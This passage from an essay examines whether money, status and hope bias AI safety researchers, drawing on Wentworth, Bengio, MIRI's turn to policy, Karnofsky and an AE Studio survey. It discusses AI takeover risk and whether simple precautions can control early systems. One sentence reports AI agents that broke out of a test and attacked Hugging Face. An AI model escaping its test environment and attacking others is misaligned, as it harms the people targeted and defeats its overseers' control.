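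There is better evidence that funding arrangements push people towards quick results. A junior researcher wrote that he had spent too long grinding out papers, and that he would have stopped sooner if his short grants had not required visible progress. Somebody at MATS, the training programme, agreed that new researchers should not face six-month grant deadlines, and hoped to give some of them one to two years of unconditional funding. Funders could test the effect of deadlines by choosing the recipients of such funding by lottery. If the winners moved to harder problems, the deadlines were probably to blame. If they kept working on easier ones, either the flinch Wentworth describes would be the reason, or his critics would be right that the easier problems are the better choice.

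Without something like this, the charge of flinching is nearly impossible to refute. Wentworth writes that if you argue a flincher out of one rationalisation, she will find another. But a researcher with several good reasons for her project would also offer a second if someone rebutted the first. Critics can also turn the charge on Wentworth. One observed that he likes the physicist's approach to alignment and was complaining that others have different tastes.

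Wentworth adds an example in which only the person in charge needs a motive. The head of an AI company wants to win the race and also needs a safety strategy. He meets two thinkers, one whose theory rules out racing and one whose theory might permit it if read generously, and he adopts the second theory. Both thinkers may have stated their views honestly, and the employees he then hires to carry out the strategy may be honest too, but his preference has still determined what they all work on.

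Money and status may also bias beliefs. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group in Prague, wrote in a 2026 discussion that in early 2023 his group had thought of ways to make language models more capable. They chose not to publish the ideas and worked on theory, then had trouble keeping people and raising money, although funding has since improved. Kulveit thinks most people can't keep turning down money and status, and that they come to believe their work does no harm. He thinks intelligence doesn't protect against this, because clever people produce cleverer justifications. His group's history shows how strong these incentives can be, but the claim that they change what people believe rests on his judgement of colleagues.

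### Bengio's account of his own resistance

The clearest testimony comes from Yoshua Bengio, describing his own experience. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* calls his reaction to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 "visceral", and he needed the whole winter and much of the spring to adjust, intellectually and emotionally, to how soon AI might surpass people. He told the magazine that it was very hard psychologically to realise that work he had thought would be great for humanity might be catastrophic.

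That May, the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio (2023) denies having said so and describes what he had been struggling with. He connects it to the wider question of why leading AI researchers who are generally rational and share humanist values disagree so strongly about catastrophic risk. He writes that for most of his career he ignored the possibility that others would use his research harmfully, which he now thinks was "wrong and short-sighted", and that he also paid too little attention to the danger of losing control of superhuman AI.

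Bengio then turned his research towards safety and in 2025 founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

His account fits a motivated estimate. He had a strong interest in believing that his life's work was harmless, and the belief kept one of the world's most capable AI researchers away from safety research for years. But he also gives an ordinary reason for his earlier view: his results seemed very far from human abilities. Until about a decade before he wrote, most people in AI would have agreed. ChatGPT was new evidence, and someone with no emotional stake would have changed their mind too.

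Bengio's months of adjustment are a better sign of motive than his original mistake, because he had already seen the evidence and still found the conclusion hard to accept. But a surprise that large takes time to work through, and having changed his mind, he may remember honest doubt as resistance. He was also not a safety worker when he held the comfortable belief, so his case is better evidence of how a low estimate of the danger can keep people out of the field than of how hope affects those already in it.

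### MIRI's move from research to policy

Pessimists can also change their work to suit their estimates, and MIRI is the most prominent example. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on the mathematical foundations of the problem, and in 2017 it began a programme that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed". MIRI spent the next two years regrouping, and during that time Yudkowsky published his post about dying with dignity.

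In 2023 MIRI began to prioritise policy and public communication over research. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the change in an update at the start of 2024. The main aim was now an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better. According to Bourgon, MIRI changed its priorities because it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hopeful about communication.

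Bourgon cited events to support both reasons. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, which suggested that there was less time left. In a poll of most of its researchers that autumn, the median forecast put AGI nine years away. If that is right, research that needs fifteen years is worth little. The public had also responded better than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article in TIME was the magazine's most-read page for a week, the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement on extinction risk, and the majority leader opened a US Senate forum by asking those present for their p(doom).

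MIRI has kept to this course. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that calls for an international halt.

Motive could explain the change. When a research programme fails, the people who ran it may find it comforting to think that nobody could have succeeded. The failure is weak evidence of that. Suppose there was a 50 percent chance that somebody could solve alignment in time, and that even if somebody could, MIRI's approach had an 80 percent chance of failing. Its failure should then lower the chance that anybody could succeed only to 44 percent. One of Wentworth's commenters, whom MIRI had once supported, praised its early work but blamed some of its troubles on hubris, poor organisation and too little attention to earlier research. Those faults are MIRI's own and are little evidence of how hard alignment is.

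The evidence still explains the change better. Bourgon's reasons rest mainly on public events of 2023, at about the time of the decision, whereas the disappointment dates from 2020. Somebody who wanted to feel good about a new job would also rate its prospects higher than MIRI did. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed very unlikely to save us, and that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to. MIRI had changed course before when it decided it was wrong, most dramatically in 2003. It also published a dissent from one of its own people, who thought research was its real strength and that it should keep doing a substantial amount of it.

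The events of 2023 are reasons to move some effort from research to policy, but they don't show that MIRI's level of pessimism is right. An organisation could reasonably have made the same move whether it put the chance of a technical solution at 1 percent or 30 percent.

MIRI's despair may also have affected other people's research choices. The same commenter said that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that any research of that type was doomed. The commenter added that such extreme pessimism drains motivation and naturally leads people to think that if MIRI is right we are doomed anyway, so we might as well assume it is wrong. If so, MIRI's pessimism led others to make the convenient assumption that Yudkowsky had warned about. A reader of Bourgon's update feared a similar result and predicted that MIRI would win little political influence but would put people off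 technical work. Neither gave figures, and the number of people in technical safety has grown since.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, was more hopeful about much the same situation in early 2023. In "Success without dignity", he argued against Yudkowsky that humanity has a "nontrivial" chance (he meant more than about 10 percent) of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries. He thought that, with a good deal of luck, fairly simple precautions might be enough to keep the first roughly human-level systems under control, and those systems could then help with the harder problems that follow.

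Karnofsky insisted that he wasn't telling anyone to relax. He thought things could go many different ways, and that extra effort matters most when they can. The arithmetic supports this, since the same proportional improvement in the odds adds far more to the chance of survival at 50 percent than at 1 percent. A hopeful estimate, if accurate, can therefore be a reason to work harder on ordinary, imperfect safety measures. Someone who shares MIRI's estimate will expect little from such measures and look for a way to stop the race.

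A critic could find a motive for either man's view. Yudkowsky had spent two decades warning of disaster, and Karnofsky later went to work for Anthropic, which builds the kind of AI systems they disagree about. They say they disagree about whether simple precautions would work, which new evidence can inform. The attack on Hugging Face, by agents that had broken out of a test, counts against relying on simple precautions as companies now apply them. But people noticed the attack and survived it, which is roughly the kind of luck Karnofsky had in mind.

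### Researchers who stayed without expecting success

The researcher's argument for believing 60 percent was that anybody who believed 30 would quit. A spring 2024 survey gives some idea of whether safety workers behave that way. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report the answers of about 125 alignment researchers, whom their company, AE Studio, found mostly through LessWrong. Most were under 30 years old, and 18 percent led or helped to lead an organisation. They were working on alignment even though, in general, they did not believe that the research was on track to solve the problem before AGI arrived, or that existing approaches covered the plausible options well.

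This is evidence against the claim that everyone who expects failure leaves. It can't show how many do, because people who had already quit weren't surveyed. The question was also about the whole field, so a respondent could expect the field to fall short and still think that her own project had good odds or that a partial solution would help.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that the same respondents were more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be. People who kept their hopes to themselves had apparently mistaken one another for pessimists. A team leader could correct that mistake by sharing the survey results, which might raise morale without anyone adopting a motivated estimate.

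Respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability and least enthusiastic about theory, which fits Wentworth's description. Berg and colleagues suspect that people favour the first two because progress there is tangible, measurable and prestigious. But the survey did not ask for reasons, and AE Studio specialises in neglected approaches, so it has an interest in finding the popular ones overrated.

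AE Studio found that respondents' answers to personality and moral questionnaires predicted their views on alignment questions better than chance. For instance, people who cared less about distant rewards were somewhat more favourable to theoretical work. That correlation was only 0.19, which accounts for about 4 percent of the variation, and a company that tests many such links will find a few by luck. Even a solid link would not prove that motives shaped these views, since people with different temperaments may have read different things.

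The people who led organisations, perhaps 22 in all, were markedly more optimistic than other respondents. AE Studio measured this with questions that did not mention AI, such as whether they saw themselves as glass-half-full people. Cheerful people may be more willing to start an organisation and keep it going through bad years, or running one that survives may make a person cheerful. Most people in the field thought it was not on track, but AE Studio did not report whether the leaders' own estimates of success were higher than everyone else's.
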